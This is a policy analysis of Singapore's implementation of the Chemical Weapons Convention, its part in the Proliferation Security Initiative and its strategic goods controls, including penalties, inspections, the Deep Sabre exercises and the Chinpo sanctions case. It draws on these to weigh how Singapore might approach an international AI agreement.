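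### Penalties and the status of inspectors

Singapore's Act sets these maximum penalties, in Singapore dollars:

| Offence | Fine | Prison |
|---|---|---|
| Using, making, keeping or transferring a chemical weapon | $1 million | life |
| Unlicensed activity with a Schedule 1 chemical | $100,000 | 10 years |
| Unlicensed activity with other controlled chemicals | $10,000 | 2 years |
| False or misleading statement in a declaration | $10,000 | 2 years |
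| Obstructing or deceiving an inspector | $15,000 | 12 months |
| Disclosing a company's confidential information | $6,000 | 12 months |
| Failing to report or keep records | $6,000 | 6 months |

The smaller fines would be minor for a large chemical company. Managers risk more, because a director or manager whose consent or neglect led to the company's offence is also guilty and can go to prison.

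The Act would now cover much of the trade that supplied Iraq. A trader who landed thiodiglycol in Singapore and loaded it onto another ship would need a licence, because the Act treats this as an import and an export. But the licence rule does not cover cargo that stays on the ship that brought it, or a broker whose goods never pass through Singapore. The Act's weapons offences, which also apply to Singapore citizens abroad, could cover such a broker only if the broker knowingly helped a weapons programme. Otherwise, only Singapore's general export controls could apply to the deal.

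The OPCW designates its inspectors, who carry an identity certificate from the head of Singapore Customs. They can enter a plant only with the consent of the person in charge or under a warrant. A manager who turns them away when they have no warrant commits no offence. Customs can then ask a magistrate for a warrant, which normally lasts 14 days and permits reasonable force.

Foreign Minister S Jayakumar presented this rule to Parliament as a safeguard for companies, saying it would "allay any concern over the intrusive nature" of inspections (*Second Reading Speech by Foreign Minister Prof S Jayakumar in Parliament*, 2000). The rule carries a small legal risk because a magistrate could refuse a warrant for an inspection that the convention obliges Singapore to accept. The Act reduces this risk by requiring anyone who exercises a power or discretion under it to take Singapore's treaty obligations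 into account.

The Act also protects inspectors from prosecution for weapons offences when they act under its authority, such as when they handle a sample of nerve agent. It does not give them general immunity from arrest or lawsuits. The convention promises inspectors protections similar to those of diplomats, so Singapore has to provide these through other legislation.

### Three years without a statute

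Singapore ratified the convention in May 1997, but Parliament did not pass the Act until 25 April 2000. The Act took effect on 1 June 2000, almost three years after the convention became binding on Singapore. With the Additional Protocol a few years later, the government changed the law before it accepted the duty.

Jayakumar did not explain the delay, but he described how Singapore had managed without a statute. Companies had voluntarily sent annual declarations to the national authority since 1997 and had already built them into their work schedules. Most of the three years passed before the government introduced the bill, which Parliament passed about two months after its first reading.

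The voluntary system let Singapore report to the OPCW, but it relied on companies' goodwill. Until June 2000, officials could not use the Act to make a company disclose its activities or admit an inspector. Singapore may have learned from this by the time it prepared for the Additional Protocol. Still, the chemical case involved private companies, as an AI agreement would, and the legal powers to compel them came late.

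### Fast and slow updates

Singapore can act quickly when the convention's lists of chemicals change, because the minister can amend the Act's list by order. In November 2019 the convention's members added the Novichok nerve agents, one of which an attacker had used in Britain the year before. Enviliance's *Singapore adds new substances covered by Chemical Weapons Prohibition Act* says this was the first addition since the convention took effect. Singapore's order took effect on 7 June 2020, the same day as the international change.

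The government did not ask Parliament to regulate the transport of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals within Singapore until January 2019. In *Transcript of the Second Reading Speech*, Maliki (2019) recalled that a religious cult had moved tons of precursors to its laboratory before releasing sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Under the bill, companies would need approval to move more than a set quantity of the chemicals, and inspectors could stop vehicles, seize goods and make arrests. Customs had consulted 101 companies, which were "generally amenable".

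That November, Ratnam told the OPCW's members in *National Statement of Singapore* that Singapore had amended its legislation during the year to strengthen controls on all scheduled chemicals. But the official text of Singapore's Act as of December 2021 contains none of the transport provisions, so they had evidently not come into force almost three years after the debate. Anyone making a forecast for AI should therefore check when a control takes effect, since a government can truthfully report a new law years before then.

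Singapore may have closed much of the gap in another way. Since 21 August 2023, the National Environment Agency and the Singapore Civil Defence Force have regulated 47 scheduled chemicals jointly with Singapore Customs. 3E, a company that tracks chemical regulation, reports that the environment agency covers 35 of them as hazardous substances and the civil defence force covers 12 as flammable materials. A company that handles more than the exempt amount needs approval from the relevant agency as well as its Customs licence. Maliki had said both agencies already controlled the transport of such materials, so the change probably extended transport controls to the 47 chemicals.

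In November 2025 Singapore told the convention's annual conference that it took the enforcement of its domestic laws seriously. *Statement by Ambassador Lim Hong Huai, Permanent Representative of Singapore* (Lim, 2025) contains no figures to support this. Lim also welcomed the OPCW's new working group on AI and its plan to hire AI advisers. Singapore's DSO National Laboratories is among the laboratories the OPCW has designated to analyse environmental and biomedical samples.

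### Sites, inspections and prosecutions

The clearest count of affected companies comes from Jayakumar, who used information from 1999 to tell Parliament that fewer than 60 companies would need licences and that only eight of them would face routine international inspections. Customs consulted 101 companies in 2018, but that figure does not update his count because it includes members of an industry association as well as licence holders.

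Singapore Customs does not say on its convention and inspection pages how many sites the country declares, how many inspections it has received or whether it has prosecuted anyone. The OPCW reports 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries between 1997 and August 2025, but gives no national figures. An equal split would be about 60 inspections per country, or about two a year. Singapore's number could be well above or below that, since it has a large chemical industry but probably few sites compared with China or the United States.

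Singapore Customs can settle certain offences for a payment of up to $5,000 without going to court, so even a full list of court cases would miss some enforcement. Outsiders can therefore read Singapore's rules in detail but have little way to judge how strictly officers apply them.

### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover declared plants. If a government suspects that another member is hiding something, it can request a challenge inspection, which brings OPCW inspectors to a site at short notice. The accused state cannot refuse, and only the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection, by a three-quarters majority. Singapore's Act provides for these inspections, and Customs tells companies that member states must accept them and cooperate fully.

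No government had requested a challenge inspection by October 2025, more than 28 years after the convention took effect. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that members have instead asked for operations designed for each case, in countries including Syria, Ukraine and Malaysia. Governments may also hesitate to make a public accusation that an inspection could fail to prove.

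Recent disputes have stayed at the milder stage of requests for clarification. In March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom sent Russia such a request under the convention, and Russia replied eight days later. France followed up in May, as OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026) records.

By May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not named the airports or other entry points that inspectors should use for a short-notice visit. The OPCW warns that such gaps could seriously affect how quickly it can respond. Singapore has accepted the strongest inspection right in any of its weapons treaties, but nobody knows how it would react if another state used that right against one of its companies.

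### What the industry gets in return

Jayakumar gave Parliament a commercial reason for belonging to the convention as well as a security one. Members may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it. If Singapore had stayed out, its companies would have lost their suppliers and customers for these chemicals in member countries.

Inspections were a modest burden to accept in return for that access. They affected few companies, and trial visits in Singapore and elsewhere had caused "only minimal disruptions". Foreign rivals also had to accept them, and by September 2025 only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remained outside the convention.

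Singapore has let foreign inspectors into a profitable industry, under rules that protect commercial secrets and also apply to its competitors. It would have good reason to accept an AI agreement on similar terms, even one that sent inspectors into data centres. The chemical case is much weaker evidence that Singapore would accept an agreement that required constant monitoring or left out major competitors.

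## What has Singapore done in the Proliferation Security Initiative?

Unlike the weapons treaties, which set out what Singapore must do, the PSI lets each participant decide how much to do. Singapore joined within a year of the launch, belongs to the small group that plans the initiative's work, and has hosted four exercises, all called Deep Sabre. It has apparently not given foreign navies standing permission to board its ships, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever stopped a real shipment under the PSI.

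### The ship that got away

In December 2002 a Spanish warship, acting on American intelligence, stopped the *So San*, which was carrying missile parts from North Korea to Yemen. The Congressional Research Service explains that the boarding was legal because the North Korean registry listed no ship of that name. The search party found 15 Scud-type missiles, 15 warheads and missile fuel oxidiser hidden on board. But neither Spain nor the United States had a legal basis to seize the cargo, so they released the ship. The incident helped prompt President Bush to announce the PSI five months later.

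The participants at first disagreed about what they were allowed to do. John Bolton, the American official in charge of the initiative, took a broad view after a meeting in Brisbane in July 2003. According to BASIC's *Interdiction Under the Proliferation Security* (2018), he told a newspaper that states could stop a suspected ship if it showed no flag, if it flew a "flag of convenience" (one taken from a foreign registry to save money or avoid regulation), if its home country agreed, or in self-defence. A group of American critics asked whether a Security Council statement from 1992 was enough to justify force on the high seas.

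The participants adopted a more cautious text in Paris that September. *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, by a professor of international law at the US Naval War College, describes that text as a political basis for action by one state or several.

### What a participant undertakes

The Paris text, the Proliferation Security Initiative's *Statement of Interdiction Principles*, has four parts. Participants undertake to:

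1. take effective measures, alone or with others, to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, their delivery systems and related materials to and from states and groups "of proliferation concern";
2. exchange information quickly, protect each other's secrets, and commit resources to interdiction;
3. review their national laws and strengthen them where necessary;
4. take specific actions against suspect cargo, as far as national and international law permit.

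The specific actions cover most ways of moving goods. A participant should not carry such cargo or let anyone under its jurisdiction do so. It should search suspected ships that fly its own flag, and "seriously consider" letting other states search them. It should stop suspected ships in its own waters, and make suspected aircraft land for inspection or refuse them its airspace. Most importantly for Singapore, a participant should inspect ships or aircraft and seize the cargo if traffickers use its ports or airfields for transhipment.

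The statement does not list the countries of concern. The participants in each case decide which countries qualify, so Singapore can stay out of an operation it dislikes. This arrangement also explains some of the early suspicion of the PSI, because a country outside the initiative had no say in whether its trade became a target.

None of this creates a new power to board a ship. Officials look for any existing legal ground that fits, which the Congressional Research Service compares to a police officer stopping a suspicious car for a broken tail-light. Other states cannot legally interdict government ships and aircraft, so the method does not work on them. In 2002, for example, a Pakistani military aircraft picked up missile parts in North Korea, and the PSI would have offered no way to stop it.

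### Whose consent a boarding needs

A state's power over a foreign merchant ship depends on where the ship is. The main rules come from the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which Singapore has joined. A ship's flag state is the country where its owner has registered it.

| Where the ship is | Whose permission matters | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| In port | the port state's | its officers need a domestic law that covers the cargo |
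| Territorial waters, up to 12 nautical miles from the coast | the coastal state's, in some circumstances | foreign ships have a right of innocent passage |
| A strait used for international navigation | normally the flag state's | bordering states may not hamper or suspend passage |
| The high seas | the flag state's | exceptions include piracy and ships without a nationality |

Lawyers disagree about the second row because the convention does not say clearly whether a ship's passage is still innocent if it carries weapons materials. The third row limits Singapore more. The Singapore Strait is so narrow that ships pass through the territorial waters of Singapore, Indonesia or Malaysia, but they keep a strong right to continue. Singapore can therefore search a ship that calls at its port much more easily than one that sails past.

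In October 2003 the United States got around these limits by asking a shipowner to cooperate. The *BBC China*, a German-owned ship, was carrying Malaysian-made parts for uranium centrifuges to Libya. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States reportedly asked the owner to divert it to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials searched it. Some American officials called this a PSI success, while others described it as a separate operation.

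### Singapore's place among the planners

Eleven states drew up the principles, and Singapore joined this core group in early 2004, a few months before Russia. The Operational Experts Group later replaced the core group. It brings together military, police, intelligence, legal and diplomatic officials to discuss threats and plan exercises. The Congressional Research Service listed 21 member states in 2018, and Singapore was the only one from Southeast Asia.

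Singapore has also done some of the group's routine work. In August 2017 it hosted more than 70 experts from 18 of the member states, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Singapore hosts Proliferation Security Initiative Operational Experts Group Meeting* (2017). The experts discussed gaps in the initiative and agreed to do more to reach companies and governments that had not endorsed it.

### Four exercises called Deep Sabre

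| Date | People | Countries, including Singapore | Ships and aircraft | Main activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2005 | about 2,000 | 13 | 10 ships, 6 aircraft | interdiction at sea, port search |
| October 2009 | 2,000 | 22 | 18 ships, 8 aircraft | boarding at sea, port search |
| September 2016 | over 800 | 21 | no figure published | policy simulation, interdiction at sea, port search |
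| October 2021 | 130 | 23 | no sea phase | seminars and a table-top exercise, partly online |

The 2005 exercise was the seventeenth under the PSI and the first in Southeast Asia. According to Singapore's Ministry of Defence, the scenario involved a merchant ship carrying dual-use chemicals to a buyer "of proliferation concern". Pioneer's *Port Search Mission Accomplished* (2005) reports that ships and aircraft found and tracked the vessel, and the participants asked the master to go to port voluntarily. When the master refused, they obtained the flag state's consent and diverted the ship to Singapore.

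In the port search, at the Pasir Panjang container terminal, operators scanned the container with gamma rays, and a military team specialising in chemical, biological, radiological and explosive hazards checked its seams for leaks. Customs officers then opened and unloaded it, and the military team took samples for a laboratory. The head of Singapore Customs said afterwards that the agencies would know their roles "in a real situation".

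The 2009 exercise began with a suspect ship due to pass through Singapore's waters. *Multinational, Inter-Agency Cooperation at PSI Exercise* (Quek, 2009) describes how officers from several countries pooled intelligence and planned the response at a combined centre. A team from the navy, the Police Coast Guard and the immigration authority's anti-smuggling officers boarded the ship, checked its documents and noticed a spill around one container. After specialists confirmed that the ship posed no danger to the port, the boarding team secured it and had it towed in. Robots took samples from the container, and customs officers resealed and impounded it. American, Japanese and Australian teams also demonstrated their own methods of inspecting cargo.

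The 2016 exercise gave more time to decisions made before anyone boards a ship. MINDEF's *Singapore hosts Third Proliferation Security Initiative Exercise* (2016) reports that officials from customs, border control, defence, foreign affairs and legal agencies worked through policy dilemmas in a simulation. The exercise still included a simulated interdiction and a port search led by Singapore Customs. The total of 21 countries slightly overstates participation because it includes some that attended only the opening ceremony.

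The pandemic moved most of the 2021 exercise online. MINDEF's *Singapore Hosts Fourth Proliferation Security Initiative Exercise* (2021) lists 22 other countries, all of which attended virtually. At least one delegation was very small. The New Zealand Defence Force's log of its exercises, *OIA 2026 5790 Exercise information* (2026), lists three virtual participants. Over the two days of the exercise, the delegations attended seminars and planned how to stop shipments of controlled substances and explosive weapons-related materials.

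Attendance at the exercise fell by more than 90 per cent between 2009 and 2021, which on its own would suggest that the PSI has faded. The pandemic explains some of the fall, but attendance had already dropped by more than half by 2016, when the exercise still had a sea phase, so the organisers were probably also putting less weight on large naval drills.

### From boarding parties to finance and export controls

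When Zaqy opened the 2021 exercise, he said the PSI had shifted its focus from military interdiction at sea to newer problems such as export controls and proliferation financing, which means raising or moving money for weapons programmes. He cited a draft UN report that said North Korean hackers had stolen more than US$300 million for such programmes, and he warned about cryptocurrency.

The shift began well before 2021. The Congressional Research Service records that 66 PSI states met in Poland in June 2006 to discuss working with business to cut off such funds. By 2016 Singapore's ministers were also stressing goods with ordinary civilian uses. *Speech by Senior Minister of State for Defence* (Maliki, 2016) points out that these goods are hard to track and that it is hard to prove a buyer wants them for a weapon. Customs officers and bank staff see orders and payments, so they are better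 placed than a warship's crew to notice a suspicious buyer.

In 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, Zaqy also said that 3D printing and advances in AI had increased access to weapons of mass destruction. The report he cited was about 3D printing, and he gave no separate evidence for AI. His concern was that AI might help somebody build an older kind of weapon. A government can hold that view without accepting any limit on AI development, so the remark is only an early sign of awareness.

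The initiative still includes naval drills. Japan hosted Exercise Pacific Shield in Tokyo from 2 to 4 December 2025, with experts from 26 countries. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2025), they discussed cryptocurrency and "intangible technology transfers", such as sending a design by email. Japanese, Australian, South Korean and American forces also held a live exercise at sea. Singapore's forces did not take part. The department doesn't name the 26 countries, though Singapore would normally attend as one of the region's six regular hosts.

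New Zealand hosted the next exercise, Maru, in Auckland in November 2026. Maritime NZ's *Keeping our ports secure* (2026) describes a test of port security with the country's customs service, its defence force and the Port of Auckland. The agency doesn't name the foreign participants.

Since 2014, Singapore, the United States, New Zealand, Australia, Japan and South Korea have taken turns hosting PSI exercises. With Maru 2026, each has hosted twice. Singapore volunteered to host one in 2005, when there was no rota and none of its neighbours had done so. Its 2016 and 2021 exercises are weaker evidence of its enthusiasm, because they were its turns in the rota.

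### What it costs to take part

Singapore gave up no legal rights by endorsing the principles, can decline any request, and could probably leave quietly. Russia belonged to the experts group and took part in Deep Sabre in 2005 and 2016, but it is not among the 116 names on the Proliferation Security Initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024).

The initiative charges no fees, and each government pays for its own people and ships. Singapore has not published what the exercises cost, but the sum may be modest by military standards, judging by American funding. The Congressional Research Service reports that the US Congress let the Pentagon commit US$4 million to the PSI in the 2017 budget year from its main programme for reducing weapons threats.

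The larger potential cost is lost trade. If Singapore searched many more containers than its rivals did, shipping companies could move their business to nearby Malaysian ports. The principles limit this risk because they call for searches only on reasonable suspicion, and Singapore decides what counts as reasonable.

In return, Singapore gains practice, intelligence contacts and goodwill in Washington. A month before the first Deep Sabre exercise, Singapore and the United States signed a framework agreement for closer defence cooperation. Joining the PSI therefore suited Singapore's foreign policy as well as its interest in non-proliferation, and an outsider can't tell from the record how much each motive mattered.

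### Objections from Indonesia, Malaysia and China

Singapore's neighbours were wary of the initiative. Singapore was the only Southeast Asian country listed as taking part in the 2005 exercise. In 2006, Indonesia turned down an American request to join. Its government argued that the PSI could conflict with the law of the sea and infringe Indonesia's sovereignty, and that a small group of countries had created it outside any multilateral process. Malaysia was also protective of its sovereignty, and in 2004 both governments had objected strongly to reports that American forces might patrol the Strait of Malacca.

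These worries had some basis, because most of the sea lanes around Singapore run through Indonesian or Malaysian waters, and foreign warships chasing suspected cargo could easily end up there. Bolton's broad claims in 2003 probably added to the worries.

China's objection was mainly legal. SIPRI's *The Proliferation Security Initiative* singles out China among the states concerned that PSI activities might break international law, or at least lack its authority. According to the Congressional Research Service, American drafts of resolution 1540 had called on states to interdict shipments where necessary. China raised the same objection in the Security Council, and the final text asks for "cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking" instead.

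Singapore replied publicly that the PSI works within national and international law. In the 2005 scenario, the participants showed how this could work. They asked the master first, then obtained the flag state's consent, and left the search to Singapore's civilian officers in port. A government worried about American warships seizing cargo at will could see that the participants had rehearsed a different procedure. But the exercise was scripted, so it couldn't show what the United States would do if a flag state refused.

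Singapore also invited countries that had doubts about the PSI. China and Malaysia attended in 2016, when Maliki counted 18 states that had endorsed the PSI's principles and three that had not. Those three must have been China, Laos and Myanmar, because the other countries on the guest list all appear among the PSI's participants. Malaysia had therefore endorsed the principles by then. Before joining, it had observed a Japanese exercise in October 2007. In 2021 all nine of Singapore's fellow ASEAN members attended, including Indonesia.

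| Position in November 2024 | ASEAN members in 2021, and China |
|---|---|
| Endorsed the principles | Brunei, Cambodia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam |
| Had not endorsed, but had attended Deep Sabre | China, Indonesia, Laos, Myanmar |

Singapore was right that the region would become more comfortable with the PSI, although it is unclear how much its diplomacy contributed. Malaysia had a separate reason to reconsider, after investigators traced Libya's centrifuge parts to a Malaysian factory. Singapore joined early, while its two closest neighbours were still objecting, so their disapproval alone would probably not keep it out of an AI agreement. China's disapproval might matter more, but the PSI provides little evidence on this because China only criticised it on legal grounds and later sent people to the exercises.

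### Permission in advance

The principles call only for a participant to consider letting others board its ships. Some countries have gone further and signed ship-boarding agreements with the United States. If American officials suspect a ship registered in a partner country, they ask that country's government to confirm the registration and authorise a boarding and search. The Congressional Research Service reports that the partner typically has two hours to refuse. Permission to board does not always include permission to seize the cargo.

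By August 2018 the United States had 11 such agreements, none of them with Singapore. The partners included Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which have the world's three largest ship registries. Singapore's registry is also among the largest, so an agreement would have been useful. Without one, American officials who want to board a Singapore-registered ship on the high seas have to ask Singapore each time and wait for an answer.

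The lack of an agreement is weaker evidence of reluctance than it may appear. The United States gave priority to flags of convenience because it wanted quick access to ships that their home governments supervise loosely. A 2012 SIPRI study, cited by the Congressional Research Service, estimated that such ships accounted for more than 70 per cent of the reported cases over two decades in which ships carried narcotics, dual-use goods or destabilising military equipment. The International Transport Workers' Federation, which keeps the usual list of these registries, did not include Singapore's. The other members of the experts group had no agreement either, including Japan, Greece and Norway, which all have large merchant fleets. The United States may never have asked Singapore for one.

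A treaty offers a similar arrangement to every country. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2005 protocol to the convention on unlawful acts against shipping requires its members to make it a crime to transport materials for weapons of mass destruction by sea, and sets up a procedure for boarding ships with the flag state's consent. A member can give that consent in advance, let it follow automatically if it does not reply within four hours, or keep deciding case by case.

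Singapore joined the original 1988 convention but is probably not a member of the 2005 protocol. The foreign ministry's list of seven treaties on weapons of mass destruction leaves the protocol out, though the ministry might class it as a maritime treaty. If Singapore has stayed out, a plausible obstacle for a shipping centre is the duty to create new criminal offences for shippers and crews. The boarding rules are unlikely to be the main reason, because Singapore could have joined and still judged each request separately. Slow ratification would not be unusual either, since the United States, which promoted the protocol, signed it in 2006 but did not ratify it until 2015.

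Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, Singapore accepts inspectors from an international body. A boarding agreement with the United States would instead give one powerful state quick access to Singapore's ships. An AI agreement with its own inspectorate would therefore fit Singapore's record better than one that relied on American officials to inspect Singapore's data centres.

### Real interdictions

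American officials published some totals of PSI interdictions in the early years, but didn't break them down by country, so the totals don't measure Singapore's part. Condoleezza Rice, then secretary of state, credited the PSI with 11 interdictions in the nine months before its second anniversary. Another official counted roughly two dozen between April 2005 and April 2006, and said they had stopped exports to Iran's missile and nuclear programmes.

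They are also poor evidence about the PSI itself. The Congressional Research Service notes that governments were already cooperating on interdictions before 2003 and might have stopped the same shipments without it. A rise in interdictions could also result from better intelligence or more smuggling. Governments often keep the operations secret, and they now seem to feel less need to label an operation a PSI success.

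The official accounts of Deep Sabre don't mention any real case in which Singapore stopped a ship at sea under the initiative. The reason is unclear. Singapore may have done very little, or it may have acted on tips from its partners and kept quiet to protect the source. It may also have seized goods in port under its own export control law, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, in which case nobody had a reason to mention the PSI.

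The four exercises are good evidence that Singapore's navy, coast guard, customs and immigration officers can search a ship together, and that the government is willing to prepare for such a search publicly. But the organisers chose the ship, made sure the container held something suspicious, and arranged for the flag state to consent. No shipping company lost money or threatened to take its business to Malaysia. A real request would usually come with incomplete intelligence about a paying customer's cargo, and Singapore would have to decide within hours whether to hold the ship. If states agreed to track advanced AI chips, Singapore would probably be quick to host the first practice inspection, but its PSI record gives little indication of how often it would open a real container.

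## How well does Singapore police the goods that pass through it?

Singapore's main law on weapons-related cargo is the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, which took effect on 1 January 2003. Its export controls follow the same lists that the leading supplier countries use, but the controls are looser for goods that only pass through Singapore. The courts have mostly given light sentences to people who traded illegally with North Korea.

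### Five activities and a catch-all

The *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002* covers five activities. The definitions below come from the Act's text on Singapore Statutes Online, and the permit rules come from Singapore Customs' *Strategic Goods Control Overview* and its other guidance.

| Activity | Meaning | When a company needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Export | sending goods out of Singapore | for everything on the control list |
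| Transhipment | unloading foreign cargo and loading it again for another country | for goods on a shorter list, or if the cargo stays too long |
| Transit | bringing in foreign cargo that leaves on the same ship or aircraft without landing | for goods on a shorter list, or if the cargo stays too long |
| Intangible transfer of technology | emailing a controlled design abroad, or putting it on a computer in Singapore that someone abroad can reach | for all listed technology |
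| Brokering | arranging a deal that moves goods between two foreign countries | for arms, ammunition, missiles and explosives |

Cargo counts as transhipment or transit only if a through bill of lading or similar document covers its journey from one foreign country to another, with no recipient in Singapore. If a Singapore company receives the goods and sells them on, the onward shipment is an export. The Act does not cover a foreign ship that sails past without stopping.

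No list can name every useful component, so the Act also has a catch-all control. It applies to unlisted goods if Customs has told the trader that they are intended or likely to be used for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for missiles that could deliver them. It also applies if the trader knows this or has reasonable grounds to suspect it. A trader accused of ignoring grounds for suspicion has a defence if he made all reasonable inquiries and the answers satisfied him.

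The catch-all does not cover ordinary military use. It also would not cover a chip that a company bought to train a commercial AI model, so an AI agreement would need its own list or catch-all. The rule on intangible transfers might be easier to adapt, because the Act's definition of technology already includes software.

For a first offence, a court can impose a fine of S$100,000 or three times the value of the goods, whichever is greater, and up to two years in prison. Customs can also settle a case out of court for up to S$10,000 per offence.

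The brokering rule exempts anyone whose only part in a deal is to provide transport, finance or insurance. This gap matters because Singapore is a shipping and banking centre. It can reach such firms only through its separate laws on UN sanctions.

### Lists that other governments write

Singapore belongs to none of the four informal groups of supplier countries that agree on which goods their members should control. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear items; the Australia Group, chemical and biological items; the Missile Technology Control Regime, missiles and drones; and the Wassenaar Arrangement, conventional arms and dual-use technology.

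Singapore copies the control lists of the four export-control groups. *Updates to Singapore's Strategic Trade Controls* (Feroz, 2025), a Customs presentation to companies, explains that the military half of the list in force since 1 December 2025 follows the 2024 Wassenaar munitions list. The dual-use half follows the EU's 2024 list, which merges the controls of all four groups.

Singapore therefore enforces technical rules that it had no vote on. It also enforces them a little late. The 2018 lists took effect there in October 2019, and the 2024 lists in December 2025. Each group admits new members only by consensus, so Singapore's absence does not prove that it is reluctant to join. Its adoption of the lists is an encouraging precedent for an AI agreement. If a group of leading countries drew up a list of controlled chips or software, Singapore could adopt it by ministerial order without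 sitting on the committee that wrote it. It might be less willing to adopt such a list than the present ones, which dozens of governments back and which put Singapore's companies at no disadvantage to their competitors.

### Why passing cargo gets lighter treatment

In principle the full control list also applies to transhipment and transit, but most listed goods do not need a permit if they go straight into a free trade zone and leave within a time limit. A free trade zone is a fenced area of the port or airport outside the normal customs territory. The Civil Aviation Authority of Singapore's *Entry, Transit and Departure of Cargo* (2025) gives the limits as 45 days for sea cargo and 21 days for air cargo. The exemption does not apply to the more sensitive goods on the two shorter lists, or to anything that the catch-all covers.

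A specialised device that encrypts traffic on a corporate network, for example, belongs to category 5A002 of the control list, which covers information security equipment. A Singapore distributor selling one to a customer in Vietnam needs a permit. According to Singapore Customs' *Individual Permit*, the distributor must apply at least five working days before loading, with documents that can include a statement from the end user.

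Now suppose that a German manufacturer sends the same device to the same customer on a through bill of lading, and port workers move it from one ship to another in Singapore. The shipment needs no permit if it stays in the free trade zone and leaves within 45 days. Information security equipment used to be on the transhipment list, but the Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore's *Changes to Permit Exemptions Under Regulations 13(2)* (2014) gave notice that Customs would remove it in January 2015. It was still absent from the full list in Singapore Customs' *Singapore's Strategic Trade Control Regime Updates* (2020). According to Feroz, the 2025 changes only updated the regulations to refer to the new control list.

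The most likely reason for the exemption is the speed and volume of the port's traffic. A five-day wait for every listed item would send business to other ports. The exporting country has also usually had a chance to refuse a licence, but that is less reassuring if its controls are weak or the buyer lied about the destination.

Officers can still search cargo that is exempt from the permit requirement and ask for its documents. Part 4 of the Act, which covers enforcement, expressly applies to free trade zones. But without a permit application, officers may have no warning that a sensitive item is in the port.

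This exemption would be an immediate problem for an AI agreement that covered hardware. The 2020 transhipment list leaves out 3A001, the main category for advanced electronic components. If Singapore added AI chips only to its main control list, a dealer could still move them through the port without a permit. The government would also have to add them to the shorter lists and accept the delays.

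### How the controls grew

In 2007, Parliament widened the powers granted by the original Act of 2003. The amendment let the minister list any military or dual-use goods and technology, and matching changes to the *Strategic Goods (Control) Regulations* (2004) took effect on 1 January 2008. Singapore's broad control list today is based on these changes.

Singapore later widened its controls on cargo passing through the country. In January 2015 Customs lengthened the transhipment list, adding items such as certain machine tools, pressure sensors and plant for separating lithium isotopes. It also created the first transit list, which included arms, ammunition and special fissile materials. In May 2019 it added 37 categories to both lists and another six to the transit list to align the two. A comparison of the 2015 and 2019 versions shows that many of the additions were missile components and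 materials, which the earlier transhipment list had largely left out.

The 2025 order was more routine. It revised about 50 entries, from explosives to sensors and aerospace equipment, and some of the changes were only editorial.

Singapore may have introduced these controls because the United States pressed for them during trade talks. The dates are consistent with this, since the two governments announced negotiations on a free trade agreement in November 2000 and signed it in May 2003, four months after the Act took effect. A UN obligation cannot have been the cause, because the Security Council did not adopt resolution 1540 until April 2004.

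But the dates fit other explanations too. The Act followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the discovery of a plot to bomb embassies in Singapore later that year, so the government had its own reasons to worry about dangerous cargo. In the Nuclear Security Summit's *National Progress Report* (2016), Singapore links its strict legislation to its desire to remain "a safe and secure trade and shipping hub". American pressure probably helped, given how much Singapore wanted the trade agreement, but we can't tell how much from the timing alone. The trade talks can't explain the expansions of 2008, 2015 and 2019, because Singapore already had its agreement by then.

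### Cases under the Act

Customs officers review documents, audit past shipments and inspect suspicious cargo at entry points and inside the free trade zones. They use intelligence and risk profiles to choose what to inspect. Singapore Customs describes a few cases in its overview of the Act but does not give the number of inspections, seizures or convictions.

In one case, a court fined a freight forwarder for exporting controlled military connectors without a permit and declaring them as ordinary ones. In another, two people were sentenced to 9 and 18 months in prison for brokering arms to Syria. In a third, a company that had not registered as a broker arranged to move expired ammunition between two foreign countries for disposal, and paid a settlement. These cases show that Singapore uses the Act against brokers as well as exporters. None involves cargo that officers found while it was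 changing ships.

### The Chinpo case

Singapore's first prosecution under its UN sanctions law concerned a voyage on which the ship never stopped in Singapore. On 11 July 2013, Panama stopped the North Korean vessel *Chong Chon Gang* on its way home from Cuba. Officials found two MiG-21 fighter jets, parts of surface-to-air missile systems, and ammunition beneath 10,500 tonnes of sugar.

Three days earlier a Singapore company, Chinpo Shipping, had paid US$72,016.76 for the ship's return passage through the Panama Canal. The Singapore High Court's judgment in *Chinpo Shipping Co (Pte) Ltd v Public Prosecutor* (2017) describes the company's close ties to North Korea. Chinpo's founder had dealt with North Korean firms since the 1970s and let the North Korean embassy use part of his office as its postal address for free. Between April 2009 and July 2013 the company made 605 payments abroad for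 North Korean clients, totalling US$40.1 million. It left ships' names off the bank forms.

The UN Panel of Experts, which monitored sanctions on North Korea for the Security Council, reported in 2014 that Chinpo had helped arrange the shipment, according to Splash247's *Singapore shipping company fined for carrying arms to North Korea*. MarineLink adds that the same UN report named the North Korean embassies in Cuba and Singapore as suspected organisers.

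A district judge fined Chinpo S$80,000 for breaking the sanctions and S$100,000 for sending money abroad without a licence. The sanctions charge rested on a rule against transferring assets that "may reasonably be used to contribute" to North Korea's nuclear, missile or other mass-destruction programmes. The judge held that prosecutors did not have to prove Chinpo knew what the payment was for. She also accepted that the weapons could contribute to the nuclear programme, because North Korea used such missiles to defend its nuclear sites.

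Chinpo appealed, arguing that it had paid for a voyage, not weapons, and that conventional arms were not "nuclear-related" anyway. In May 2017 the High Court overturned the sanctions conviction but left the one for unlicensed remittances in place. One Free Korea's *What the Chinpo Decision doesn't mean for the U.N.'s North Korea sanctions* (2017), a post on a blog that favours tougher sanctions, argues that the decision is not a persuasive precedent for reading UN sanctions narrowly.

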